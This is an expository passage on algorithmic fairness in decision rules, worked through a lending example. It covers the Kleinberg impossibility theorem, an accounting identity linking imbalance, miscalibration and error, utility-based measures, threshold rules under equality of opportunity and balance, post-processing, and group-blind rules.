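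The same conflict occurs in real systems. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2026) re-examined published results for five face-recognition algorithms. On white faces, one algorithm missed 23.3% of women and 13.8% of men, and another missed 4.2% of women and 1.2% of men. Of the five, the first had the largest difference between women and men but the smallest ratio, and the second had the reverse.

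They propose their own measure, the number of test cases needed to detect the difference statistically, with a smaller number indicating more bias. When the error rates differ by ten points, the number falls from 319 at 20% and 30% to 42 at 0% and 10%. When one rate is twice the other, it rises from 88 at 20% and 40% to 463 at 5% and 10%. The measure is thus a compromise between differences and ratios, and it remains stable as both error rates approach zero. But it depends on the choice of statistical test, and detectability isn't obviously what people mean by unfairness.

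With more than two groups or outcomes, one must also decide how to combine the gaps. *Fair Enough* (2023), a survey of fairness research on language processing, divides this into two steps, combining first across the groups within each outcome class and then across the classes. F uses addition at both steps. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) compares each group's true positive rate with that of a reference group. It tries several ways of combining the results, including a weighted average and the maximum, and notes that the literature has reached no consensus.

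Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, measure the violation as a weighted sum of the gaps between each pair of groups, and propose basing the weights on people's preferences. F with p = 1 has this form when there are two groups and two decisions, with weights of 0.965 and 0.942 in the lending example. Those weights come from the make-up of the population, not from a judgment about what is fair. Hiranandani and colleagues instead show an expert or a group of users pairs of classifiers, ask which they prefer, and use a form of binary search to infer the weights from the answers. The method assumes that people's preferences follow a weighted sum.

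### Counting what decisions do to people

The measures so far compare decisions or errors, regardless of their consequences. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, start from the utility of the people being decided about, as distinct from the lender's. They assign a value to each combination of decision and outcome, and choose a *claim differentiator*, the feature that determines which people have equal moral claims to that utility. One possible measure of a violation is the absolute difference between groups in the average utility of people with equal claims.

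If only repayers have a claim, and a loan is worth the same to each of them, this is the gap in true positive rates multiplied by the value of a loan. Equality of opportunity is therefore a special case, and Baumann and colleagues use this connection to show what it assumes. It treats loans as equally valuable to all repayers, ignores what happens to defaulters, and requires equality even if both groups end up worse off.

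The result can change when the measure also counts defaulters. Suppose a loan is worth +1 to a borrower who repays and −3 to one who defaults, refusal is worth 0, and all applicants have an equal claim. Under the lender's best rule, the average is 0.12 in group A and −0.06 in group B, so group B does worse than if everyone were refused. Under the strict rule, the averages are 0.30 and 0.12. The difference is 0.18 under both rules because the middle cell holds 30 people from each group with the same chance of repaying, so lending to them changes both averages equally. This measure therefore rates the two rules as equally unfair, although both groups do better under the strict one.

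Baumann and colleagues therefore allow *patterns of justice* other than equality. One is maximin, which selects the rule that is best for the worst-off group, here the strict rule. In their medical example, equal treatment rates would require giving a drug to more minority patients, for whom its side effects outweigh its benefits on average.

*A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (2018) also begins with benefits, but it measures inequality among individuals using indices that economists apply to incomes. The total divides into inequality between groups and inequality within them, so it can show when reducing one increases the other.

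Small gaps in rates can also come with large differences in utility. Fadina and Schmidt (2024), in *When fairness metrics fail*, imagine a college that admits 80% of applicants from each of two groups. Among those admitted, 90% of one group and 70% of the other complete their degrees. If a degree is worth 170,000 and everything else is worth nothing, the groups' average utilities differ by 0.8 × 0.2 × 170,000 = 27,200. Admitting everyone from the second group would still leave a difference of 3,400.

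They prove that any nonzero gap in the joint probabilities of decision and outcome can correspond to an arbitrarily large gap in utility if the stakes are high enough. This mostly reflects the scale of the utilities, but it shows that no single cut-off, such as 0.1, can suit every decision. If the relevant differences in probability are at most ε and those in utility are at most K, the disadvantage is at most 3εK.

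Utility-based measures depend heavily on estimates of what each outcome is worth to the people affected. If everyone has an equal claim, these measures also share a problem with demographic parity, because they can show a gap between groups even when every decision is correct. A lender that approved every repayer and no defaulter would have an F of zero, but if a repaid loan is worth +1, average utility would be 0.67 in A and 0.46 in B.

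## Can a score be balanced and calibrated at once?

The lender's score is calibrated within groups but not balanced, and the same is roughly true of COMPAS. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can have both properties only in two special cases. Matsui Smola and Smola point out that researchers on educational and employment tests had already found conflicts between definitions of fairness by the 1970s.

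### The impossibility theorem

The theorem concerns calibration within groups, balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class. If a score meets all three conditions, at least one of the following must be true:

- *Perfect prediction*: the features reveal everyone's outcome with certainty.
- *Equal base rates*: the positive class makes up the same share of each group.

The proof is short. If a score is calibrated, the scores of A's applicants in each bin add up to the expected number of A's repayers in that bin. Over all bins, A's scores therefore add up to 67, and B's to 46. Let x be the average score of defaulters and y the average score of repayers. Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups, so

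33x + 67y = 67 (group A)

54x + 46y = 46 (group B).

Each equation describes a line, and the two lines meet only at x = 0, y = 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, every defaulter must then score 0 and every repayer 1, which is perfect prediction. If the groups had equal base rates, the two lines would be identical, and any point on them would satisfy both equations.

The lender's actual score puts each group at a different point on its own line. In A, the 33 defaulters receive 14.9 points in total, and the 67 repayers fall short of full scores by the same total. Calibration requires these totals to match in every group. But A has about half as many defaulters as repayers, while B has more defaulters than repayers. If defaulters had the same average score in both groups, B's repayers would have to fall short by more than twice as much, on average, as A's.

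The proof needs only part of calibration, namely that each group's average score equals its base rate. Matsui Smola and Smola cite a result by Stewart and colleagues that relaxes this condition further, so that the averages can differ from the base rates as long as they differ by the same amount in both groups.

The theorem also assumes that the decision maker already knows the true probability for every combination of features, so better statistical methods can't get around it, and it applies to human judges as much as to algorithms. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a test that estimates the probability of carrying a disease more common in women. Either its estimates are skewed for at least one sex, or healthy people of one sex get higher estimates than healthy people of the other, or carriers of one sex get higher estimates than carriers of the other.

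When groups have equal base rates, giving everyone the base rate as a score meets all three conditions, but that score is useless for choosing between applicants. A more informative score can also meet them, but only if some calibrated scores favour one group and others favour the other, so that a mixture favours neither. Unless the most accurate score is already balanced, meeting the conditions reduces accuracy.

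Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. Suppose that each condition holds to within a relative error of ε. Then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or the positive class has an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

If ε is 1%, f(ε) is 0.105. The lender's base rates differ by 0.21, so repayers would need an average score of at least 0.895, far higher than the lender's information allows. If ε is 5%, f(ε) is 0.318, which exceeds the difference in base rates, so the theorem no longer rules anything out.

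### An accounting identity

Elzayn and Goldin worked out how large the violations must be when a score can't meet every condition. They assume only that the score is calibrated overall, meaning that a share s of all the people with score s belong to the positive class. This need not hold within each group. They then prove that

weighted imbalance + weighted miscalibration = mean squared error × difference in group share.

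The *mean squared error*, a standard measure of inaccuracy, is the average of (outcome − score)². The difference in group share is A's share of repayers minus A's share of defaulters. This difference is zero when base rates are equal. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

Imbalance in an outcome class is group A's average score in that class minus group B's. It is weighted by the class's share of the population, times group A's share of the class, times group B's share of the class. Miscalibration at a score is group A's repayment rate at that score minus group B's, weighted the same way. As with F, violations count for little where one group is nearly absent.

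In the lending example, miscalibration is zero, and imbalance comes to 0.0341:

| | Repayers | Defaulters |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in A minus average score in B | 0.1472 | 0.1367 |
| Weight | 0.1364 | 0.1024 |
| Product | 0.0201 | 0.0140 |

On the other side, an applicant who will repay with probability p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), and the mean across applicants is 0.1595. A's share is 0.593 among repayers and 0.379 among defaulters, a difference of 0.2136. Multiplying the mean squared error by this difference again gives 0.0341.

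The derivation uses the *law of total covariance*. If we sort people into categories, the covariance of two quantities is the average covariance within categories plus the covariance of the category averages. Let y be the outcome, s the score, and g a variable that is 1 for members of A and 0 for members of B.

1. Sort people by score. The part of Cov(y, g) within scores is the weighted miscalibration. Because the score is calibrated overall, the rest equals Cov(s, g).
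2. Sort people by outcome. The part of Cov(s, g) within outcomes is the weighted imbalance. The rest is the covariance of the class averages.
3. Imbalance and miscalibration therefore add up to Cov(y, g) minus the covariance of the class averages. With two outcomes, these two terms are Var(y) and Var(s), each multiplied by the difference in group share. For a calibrated score, Var(y) − Var(s) is the mean squared error.

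In the lending example, Cov(y, g) is 0.0525 and the covariance of the class averages is 0.0184, which leaves a difference of 0.0341. The impossibility theorem follows. If there is no imbalance or miscalibration, either the error or the difference in group share must be zero.

### Are accuracy and fairness complements?

Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements, because for a given population, imbalance and miscalibration add up to a smaller total when the score is more accurate. If the lender found out which of the 60 applicants in the middle cell would repay, the error would fall to 0.0875 and the total to 0.0187. If it instead ignored all its information and gave everyone the overall base rate of 0.565 as a score, the score would be perfectly balanced, but the total would rise to 0.0525. All of that would be miscalibration, because the same score would stand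 for a 67% chance of repayment in A and 46% in B.

Matsui Smola and Smola divide the gap between the groups' average scores into a part due to differences within outcome classes and a part due to predictive signal. In the lending example, a calibrated score must average 0.21 higher in A than in B, because that is the difference in base rates. Only 0.066 of this comes from the score's ability to tell repayers from defaulters. The other 0.144 comes from scoring A's members higher than B's within each class. With a perfect score, the whole 0.21 would come from the outcomes themselves.

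Enforcing a particular criterion can still reduce accuracy. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) showed that calibration is compatible with only one constraint on error rates, and that no method of satisfying both does better than randomising some of an existing classifier's predictions. In the lending example, a calibrated score can be balanced for defaulters if 94% of B's applicants, chosen at random, receive B's base rate of 0.46 as their score. The mean squared error then rises from 0.1595 to 0.196, and the gap between the groups' repayers more than doubles, from 0.147 to 0.308.

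No calibrated score can be balanced for repayers here. A calibrated score never gives repayers a lower average than their whole group, so A's repayers must average at least 0.67. With the lender's information, B's repayers can't average more than 0.630.

The total is also a net figure, so violations in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose groups A and B are the same size and half of each group repays. The lender knows a lot about A, whose members score 0.1 or 0.9, and little about B, whose members score 0.4 or 0.6. Both sets of scores are calibrated. A's repayers average 0.82 and B's 0.52, while A's defaulters average 0.18 and B's 0.48. Both gaps are 0.30 but in opposite directions, so the total is zero, although B's repayers are clearly worse off than A's. "Total unfairness budget" is therefore a misleading name. Elzayn and Goldin say they don't mean such offsets are ethically acceptable,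 and that a regulator could minimise the largest imbalance instead.

Elzayn and Goldin ran two sets of experiments on the COMPAS data, leaving race out of the features and recalibrating every model. In the first, they trained four kinds of model on a growing number of features. As the error fell, the sum of imbalance and miscalibration also fell, staying close to the predicted line. Since the identity is a theorem, this mainly shows that recalibration and finite samples don't cause much departure from it.

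The second set of experiments is more informative about practice. It tested fairness methods from two widely used software libraries, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. Methods that reduced one violation tended to increase another, and to increase the total by making the model less accurate. Another experiment used a logistic regression trained with a penalty on imbalance. As the penalty rose, imbalance fell, but miscalibration and the total grew. Balance in the positive class is the score counterpart of equality of opportunity. When the penalty applied only to imbalance in that class, imbalance in the negative class grew so much that it changed sign. On some of the other three datasets, however, both imbalances fell.

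*Beyond Incompatibility* (Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues, 2022) uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another, to move scores towards any chosen mix of the conflicting criteria. If such an adjustment keeps the score calibrated overall and doesn't change its accuracy, it can redistribute violations of the criteria but can't change their net total.

The theorem and the simple form of the identity depend on the outcome having only two values. Elzayn and Goldin give a counterexample for other outcomes. In lending, the outcome might be the share of a loan that a borrower repays, spread evenly from 0 to 1. The score is 0.75 for people who will repay more than half and 0.25 for everyone else. If group A makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower, and repayment within each half is distributed the same way in both groups, the score is calibrated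 and balanced even though it is imperfect and A repays more on average. The example depends on an unusually convenient population, and Elzayn and Goldin show that calibration and balance conflict again under fairly natural assumptions.

### Calibrated scores and balanced decisions

The impossibility theorem applies when a single output must be both calibrated and balanced. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, avoid it by requiring calibration of the score and equalised odds of the decisions based on it. They assume that the lender sees only the score and the applicant's group, and approves everyone at or above its usual threshold. A calibrated score can then produce a given decision rule exactly when, in each group, approved applicants repay at a rate at or above the threshold and refused applicants repay at a rate below it.

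In the lending example, calibrated scores can lead to balanced decisions. Suppose a rule approves everyone in the top cell of both groups, along with a random 21% of A's middle cell and 86% of B's. It approves 72.9% of repayers and 22.9% of defaulters in each group, so it satisfies equalised odds, though it earns less than the best rule. A credit bureau could produce these decisions by reporting only two scores per group, 0.866 and 0.417 in A, and 0.731 and 0.231 in B. These are the true repayment rates of the people the rule approves and refuses, so the scores are calibrated, and a lender with a threshold of 0.5 would make the same decisions as the rule. The scores are still unbalanced, as the theorem implies, since repayers average 0.744 in A and 0.595 in B.

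The scheme doesn't always work. If a default cost four times what a repaid loan earns, the threshold would be 0.8. Under any rule with equalised odds, at most 79.1% of B's approved applicants would repay, so no calibrated score could put them all above the threshold. The only solution would be to refuse everyone. Reich and Vijaykumar show that more informative features make a solution easier to find.

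They report that their method removed the racial gap in error rates from COMPAS classifications while keeping the scores calibrated. They also tested it on an American household survey, predicting who would keep up with rent, mortgage and utility payments, and required only equal true positive rates for people with more and less education. The adjustment changed these rates from 79.5% and 66.1% to 72.7% for both groups. Equalising the rates raised the lender's loss from 0.517 to 0.532, and calibration added no further loss. Leaving out sensitive features instead gave lower rates for both groups (60.3% and 51.8%) and a larger loss of 0.591.

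The scheme's main weakness is that it relies on withholding information. A lender that could see the cells would know that it was refusing most of A's middle cell and approving most of B's, although both repay at the same rate. It would earn more by ignoring the score. Reich and Vijaykumar also acknowledge that approved applicants still repay at different rates in the two groups. In the example, 86.6% repay in A and 73.1% in B.

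A calibrated score doesn't guarantee calibrated decisions. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) points out that applying one threshold to a calibrated score generally gives approved applicants different success rates in each group. Under the lender's best rule, approved applicants repay at rates of 78.8% in one group and 72.0% in the other. The paper shows how to find the best rule that equalises success rates between groups, among both approved and refused applicants. Such a rule generally can't also satisfy equalised odds, so the paper identifies which of these rules comes closest to doing so.

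### Approximate compatibility

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that the impossibility theorem matters less in practice because practitioners rarely need exact equality. They start from an equation by Chouldechova for yes/no decisions. Write p for the base rate, TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, and PPV for the share of approved applicants who repay:

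FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR.

If PPV and TPR were equal across groups in the lending example, A's false positive rate would have to be 2.4 times B's, because A's odds of repayment, p / (1 − p), are 2.4 times as high. But if both rates are small, a ratio of 2.4 may mean a difference of only a few percentage points.

Bell and colleagues counted the combinations of rates, rounded to whole percentages, that keep the groups within a given margin on all three measures. The count rose from 3,640 with no margin to 199,314 with a margin of ten points. With a margin of five points, many combinations remained even when the groups' base rates differed by up to 20 points, especially when those rates were near 50%. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' approximate theorem, which also stops imposing any restriction at about that margin, although it measures error differently.

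They then looked for fair selections in five real datasets, with 32 pairs of an outcome and a sensitive attribute. For all but three pairs, they found at least one selection size that kept all three measures within the margin without lowering PPV. One of the three exceptions was a German-language exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27.0% for rural students and 8.6% for urban ones. Commuting times by race in New York had a larger gap in base rates (20.6 points), but the rates were nearer 50%, and fair selections existed at sizes from 5% to 55% of people.

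These results show only that a suitable set of people exists, not that a model could find them from their features, because the search used the true outcomes to decide whom to select. A lender also can't judge how good the possible combinations are from their number. In the lending example, a rule can meet all three conditions within five points by approving 73% of A's top cell, all of B's top cell and 13% of B's middle cell. It earns 46 instead of 68, and no other rule within that margin earns much more.

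## Which decision rule is best under the constraint, and where does the cost come from?

How much the lender loses by enforcing fairness depends on the criterion and on what the rule may take into account. A *group-specific* rule may treat people with the same features differently according to group, and a *group-blind* rule may not. In the lending example, the lender can earn the following:

| Rule | Earnings | Cost | Repayers approved (A / B) | Defaulters approved (A / B) |
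|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 68 | 0 | 94.0% / 78.3% | 51.5% / 25.9% |
| Equality of opportunity, group-specific | 64.5 | 3.5 | 78.3% / 78.3% | 30.2% / 25.9% |
| Balance of decisions, group-specific | 62.4 | 5.6 | 72.9% / 72.9% | 22.9% / 22.9% |
| Equality of opportunity, reached only by approving more of B | 46.2 | 21.8 | 94.0% / 94.0% | 51.5% / 79.7% |
| Equality of opportunity, group-blind | 36.5 | 31.5 | 56.3% / 56.3% | 43.0% / 23.8% |
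| Balance of decisions, group-blind | 26 | 42 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

The cheapest of these constraints takes about 5% of the lender's earnings and the most expensive takes 62%.

### A price on the gap

Under equality of opportunity, the lender tries to earn as much as possible while approving the same share of repayers in each group. The standard method replaces this constraint with a penalty, subtracted from profit, that is proportional to the gap in true positive rates. The penalty per unit of gap is called a *Lagrange multiplier* and written λ.

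Suppose again that a repaid loan gains G and a default loses L. Let R_A and R_B be the expected numbers of repayers in each group, which are 67 and 46 in the example. The lender now maximises

earnings − λ × (true positive rate in A − true positive rate in B).

Approving an applicant from A who will repay with probability p adds p × G − (1 − p) × L to expected earnings. It also raises A's true positive rate by p / R_A, for which the lender pays λ × p / R_A. In B, an approval narrows the gap, so the lender receives λ × p / R_B. Approval is therefore worthwhile when

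p > L / (G + L − λ / R_A) in group A

p > L / (G + L + λ / R_B) in group B.

When λ is zero, both thresholds equal the usual L / (G + L). As λ rises, A's threshold goes up and B's goes down. If the rule the lender chooses at some λ has no gap, it is the best rule that satisfies equality of opportunity. A more profitable rule with no gap would also incur no charge, so the lender would have chosen it instead.

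Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derive these thresholds for a decision maker whose goal is accuracy (G = L = 1). They use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result about statistical tests that describes how to detect as many real effects as possible at a fixed rate of false alarms. Choosing applicants under a fairness constraint has the same mathematical form. Zeng and colleagues also prove that A's lead over B never grows as λ rises, so a simple search finds the right λ. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, work out the largest λ the search has to consider. In the lending example this is 67, the value at which A's threshold reaches 1.

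The right value is 22.3, which raises A's threshold from 0.5 to exactly 0.6 and lowers B's to 0.40. At a slightly lower value, the lender would approve all 30 people in A's middle cell, and the gap would stay at 15.8 points. At a slightly higher value, it would refuse them all, and the gap would be 11.1 points in B's favour. At 22.3, the lender is indifferent between approving and refusing them, so it can approve an average of 12.4 of the 30, chosen at random. This lowers A's true positive rate to 78.3%, the same as B's.

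The rule needs randomness only because so many people share the same probability of repaying. If probabilities were spread smoothly, two fixed thresholds would be enough. Zeng and colleagues show that when features take only a few values, the best rule generally has to randomise among people exactly at the threshold.

### The people between the thresholds

Most applicants get the same decision as before. The cost comes entirely from people between the old threshold and the new one. The lender now refuses those in A, on whom it expects a profit, and approves those in B, on whom it expects a loss. Each costs the lender the absolute value of p × G − (1 − p) × L. In the example, 17.6 refusals in A at 0.2 each come to 3.5. B adds no cost, because nobody in B has a repayment probability between 0.40 and 0.5.

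Changing decisions about people close to the old threshold costs little, since the lender was almost indifferent about them. If probabilities are smoothly spread, closing the first few points of the gap therefore costs almost nothing, and each further point costs more than the last. Zeng and colleagues prove more generally that the trade-off between error and disparity is convex. To see why, suppose a lender flips a coin to choose between two rules. Its earnings and its gap are both the averages of those under the two rules, so the best rule with that halfway gap must earn at least as much as choosing by coin flip.

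λ is also the marginal loss of utility from closing the gap. When λ is 22.3, closing the gap by one percentage point lowers utility by 0.223. This rate is the same for all 15.8 points in the lending example, because every refusal comes from the same cell.

Why does the lender refuse people from A instead of approving more people from B? The true positive rate depends only on repayers, so what matters is how much the lender gains or loses for each expected repayer it approves:

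| Repayment probability | Expected gain per loan | Expected gain per repayer approved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.00 |
| 0.6 | +0.2 | +0.33 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | +0.89 |

To close one point of the gap by lowering A's rate, the lender must refuse 0.67 of a repayer. It loses the least utility, 0.22, by refusing applicants in the middle cell. To close one point by raising B's rate, it must approve another 0.46 of a repayer. The only repayers left to approve are in the lowest cell, where there are four defaulters for each repayer, so the lender loses 1.38. Raising B's rate therefore loses about six times as much utility as lowering A's.

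The best rule under equality of opportunity therefore leaves every decision in B unchanged and takes loans away from about 18 people in A, about 11 of whom would have repaid. Philosophers call this *levelling down*. To reach equality without reducing A's approvals, the lender would have to approve 36 people from B's lowest cell, and it would lose 21.8 instead of 3.5.

The example levels down this much because its cells are coarse. If B had some applicants with a repayment probability of 0.45, the lender would lose only 0.22 per repayer by approving them, so it would approve them before refusing anyone in A's middle cell. In general, the best rule moves both groups' thresholds, and who is affected depends on how many people in each group are near the old threshold.

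The lender could also have closed the gap by refusing some of A's best applicants, but it would have earned less. Suppose a rule approves three people who each have a 0.6 chance of repaying and refuses two from the same group who each have a 0.9 chance. Each set contains 1.8 expected repayers, so approving the two instead of the three leaves the true positive rate unchanged. But the expected number of defaulters falls from 1.2 to 0.2, and the lender gains 1. Corbett-Davies and colleagues use a similar exchange to prove that group-specific thresholds are best for a court that must equalise false positive rates. Releasing low-risk defendants lowers the false positive rate faster than detaining the same number of high-risk ones raises it. The court can therefore detain more people who would have committed a violent crime without detaining any more who would not. The researchers note that the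 result still holds if the rates may differ by a fixed amount.

### Equal heights and equal points

Hardt and colleagues solve the same problem with geometry, which also covers balance. They use the *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic curve), which shows how well a score separates the two classes. For every threshold, it plots the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. In the lending example, the groups' curves pass through these points:

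| Cells approved | A: false positive rate, true positive rate | B: false positive rate, true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Top | 15.2%, 67.2% | 3.7%, 39.1% |
| Top and middle | 51.5%, 94.0% | 25.9%, 78.3% |
| All | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

The lender can reach any point on the straight line between two neighbouring thresholds by choosing between them at random. It can also reach points below the curve by using its information badly, but it can't get above the curve.

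Equality of opportunity requires both groups to be at the same height. Each group can stay on its own curve, so the lender uses all its information about both and only has to choose the height. Hardt and colleagues show how to read the cost off the graph. The lender earns 46 from A at every point on a straight line through A's most profitable point, (51.5%, 94.0%). At a height of 78.3%, this line is at a false positive rate of 19.5%, while A's curve is at 30.2%. Multiplying the difference of 10.7 percentage points by A's 33 defaulters gives a cost of 3.5. Since the cost is a convex function of the height, a computer can find the best height by repeatedly discarding part of the range.

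Balance of decisions requires both groups to have the same true and false positive rates, so they must share a point that is on or below both ROC curves. The best available points are on whichever curve is lower at each false positive rate. If one group's curve is below the other's everywhere, the lender has to make decisions about the better-predicted group as if it had less information about them than it does. Hardt and colleagues say that this gives the lender a strong incentive to improve its predictions for the group it predicts worst.

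In the lending example, the two curves cross at a false positive rate of 22.9% and a true positive rate of 72.9%, so neither is lower throughout. The lender earns the most under balance at this crossing point. The rule at this point is the one a credit bureau could bring about with calibrated scores, and it approves the top cell and part of the middle one in both groups. Repayers and defaulters in both groups get fewer loans than under the unconstrained rule. Even for B's repayers, whom the criterion might be expected to help, the approval rate falls from 78.3% to 72.9%.

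The curves cross again at 33.0% and 80.3%. A lender that chose this point would approve half of A's middle cell, all of B's, and about a tenth of B's lowest cell. It would earn 62.1 instead of 62.4 and approve about eight more repayers. So two rules can satisfy the same criterion at almost the same cost but treat applicants quite differently.

Balance has two constraints, so it needs two multipliers. If the lender had only to equalise false positive rates, it would earn 63.8 and approve 75.1% of A's repayers and 78.3% of B's, which reverses the original gap among repayers. Closing the reversed gap requires a penalty for favouring B's repayers, so the multiplier on true positive rates is −42.6, while the one on false positive rates is +47.9. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) explains that multipliers can be negative because each combines the multipliers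 for two limits, one on a gap in each direction. It uses one multiplier per group to extend the method to many groups.

Balance usually requires random decisions, because fixed thresholds can satisfy it only where the curves cross. Tang and Zhang (2022) prove in *Attainability and Optimality* that a rule with no randomness can meet equalised odds only under restrictive conditions on the data. With randomness, a useful rule exists under mild assumptions. In the lending example, if everyone in a group's cell must get the same decision, the only rules that satisfy even equality of opportunity are approving everyone and approving no one. Tang and Zhang caution that randomness may be hard to accept in high-stakes decisions, and that people may use a randomised system in ways that make its decisions deterministic again.

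### Can the lender fix a finished score?

The rules so far use only an applicant's group and repayment probability. Hardt and colleagues prove that a lender can't lose less utility under the fairness constraint by returning to the full application files, as long as the score is the true probability of repayment given everything on file, including group. They call this score the *Bayes optimal regressor*.

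The proof replaces any fair rule, however complicated, with one that uses only the score and the group. When an applicant arrives, the lender picks another applicant at random from the same group with the same score, applies the original rule to that person's file, and gives the first applicant the result. Two people with the same score are equally likely to repay, so nothing else in their files helps predict repayment. The exchange therefore leaves the joint distribution of decision, outcome and group unchanged, so the new rule has the same expected utility and is exactly as fair. The argument works for any oblivious criterion, including balance and equality of opportunity.

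A lender can therefore train its model in the usual way, ignoring fairness, and adjust the decisions afterwards. This adjustment, known as *post-processing*, requires only each applicant's score and group, plus some aggregate statistics.

Real scores are only estimates. Hardt and colleagues measure the error by comparing, for each group and outcome, the share of people above a threshold under the estimated and true scores, and taking the largest difference. If the loss from any wrong decision is at most 1, the adjusted rule's loss per person exceeds that of the best fair rule by at most 2√2 times this difference. This guarantee is useful for very good scores but loose for ordinary ones. A difference of two percentage points allows an extra loss of up to 0.057 per applicant, or 11.3 for the lender's 200 applicants, which is twice the loss from balance itself.

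The result also fails if the lender keeps only the final yes/no decisions, not the scores. Tang and Zhang show that adjusting such decisions can do worse than building the constraint into training, and never does better. In the lending example, someone who sees only the decisions can't tell A's middle cell from its top cell. To equalise true positive rates, they would have to refuse about a sixth of A's approved applicants at random, including many of the best. Equality of opportunity would then leave earnings of 60.3 instead of 64.5, and balance would leave 55.0 instead of 62.4. An auditor or contractor who receives only the decisions can therefore still enforce either criterion, but at about twice the cost in earnings.

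### Rules that can't see the group

All these solutions use different thresholds for different groups, which the law may forbid. A group-blind rule must approve the same share of each cell in both groups, so enforcing fairness this way reduces utility much more in the lending example.

Approving the whole top cell raises A's true positive rate by 28.0 points more than B's, because most of A's repayers are there. Approving the middle cell raises B's rate by 12.3 points more than A's, and approving the lowest cell raises it by 15.8 points more. A group-blind lender has to make these effects cancel. The most profitable way is to approve the entire middle cell and offset it with 44% of the top cell (12.3 / 28.0). Approving the lowest cell as well would allow the lender to approve the rest of the top cell, but the lender would lose 42 on the lowest cell and gain only 31.5 on the rest of the top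 cell.

This rule gives a loan to everyone with a 60% chance of repaying and refuses more than half of those with a 90% chance. It approves only 56.3% of repayers in each group, so B's repayers do much worse than when the lender ignored fairness. All of the cost comes from refusing about 39 of the applicants with a 90% chance, at a loss of 0.8 each. Balance requires the effects to cancel among defaulters too, and with only three cells, the lender can achieve this only by approving the same share of every cell. The best such rule approves everyone and earns 26.

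Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, explain this result. A group-blind rule can change the gap between groups only by using features that predict group membership. If the features don't predict it at all, the only way to equalise approval rates is to treat everyone alike. If they predict it perfectly, a sufficiently flexible group-blind rule can reproduce any group-specific one. If they predict it imperfectly, people's chances of approval depend partly on which group they resemble. Lipton and colleagues also prove that a group-blind rule is never more accurate than the best group-specific rule that matches its selection rate for each group. Their theorem concerns approval rates, not true positive rates, but the lending example shows the same disadvantage under equality of opportunity.

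They illustrate the problem with 2,000 simulated job candidates. Past hiring depended only on work experience, not hair length, and the women had less experience on average. They then trained a model to bring men's and women's hiring rates closer together without access to candidates' sex when making decisions. The model used hair length, so it helped some long-haired men and rejected some short-haired women whom an unconstrained model would have hired.

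By contrast, group-specific thresholds always favour the stronger candidate within a group. Lipton and colleagues add that one can also require such a rule to approve everyone in the disadvantaged group who would have been approved without the constraint. In the lending example, equality of opportunity already meets this requirement, since nobody in B loses a loan. To meet it under balance, the lender would have to move from the first crossing of the ROC curves to the second, which lowers its earnings only from 62.4 to 62.1. The requirement protects B, but the lender can still satisfy the fairness constraint by approving fewer people in A.

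Group-blind rules also give a lender under a fairness constraint an incentive to use features that predict group but not repayment. Such a feature could raise the lender's earnings by up to 28, from 36.5 to 64.5, even though it would be worthless to an unconstrained lender.

### When the best rule prefers less qualified people

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, prove a theorem that covers many fairness criteria at once. Like Baumann and colleagues, they measure fairness by the average utility of the people being decided about in each group. The average can cover the whole group, only people with a given outcome, or only people who receive a given decision. Any single number calculated from the groups' averages can serve as the fairness score. Criteria based on true positive rates, approval rates or the welfare of the worst-off group all fit this description.

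A rule is on the *Pareto frontier* if its utility can't be improved without making it less fair, and its fairness can't be improved without losing utility. Wilms and Heitz prove that every such rule applies a threshold to each group's probabilities. This holds at every level of fairness, not only at perfect equality, and regardless of whether the rule was produced by changing the data, the training or the finished score. As before, if many people in a group are exactly at the threshold, the rule may need to decide some of their cases at random.

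For some fairness scores, the best rule approves the people in a group who are below the threshold and refuses those above it. This can happen when approval benefits people who are likely to be in the positive class and harms those who are not, so that its expected effect changes sign at some probability between 0 and 1. The reversal doesn't happen with equality of opportunity, because it counts only repayers and a loan has the same value for all of them. It doesn't happen with approval rates either, for a similar reason.

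Wilms and Heitz give a simulated example that could describe a medical treatment. The decision maker gains 1 by treating someone who has the disease and loses 0.5 by treating someone who doesn't. Treatment is worth +1 to patients with the disease and −1 to the others, because of side effects. The two groups are the same size, and the average probability of disease is 45% in group 0 and 62.5% in group 1. The aim is to equalise the groups' average benefit.

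Without a fairness requirement, the decision maker treats everyone above a threshold of 0.33, and group 1 benefits more. As the permitted gap in average benefit shrinks, the best rule raises group 0's threshold, which spares some of its members a treatment that would harm them on average. It also lowers group 1's threshold, so that people who are probably healthy are treated too, and the harm to them lowers the group's average benefit. At a gap of about 0.18, everyone in group 1 is treated. To reduce the gap further, the decision maker has to refuse treatment to the members of group 1 who are most likely to be ill.

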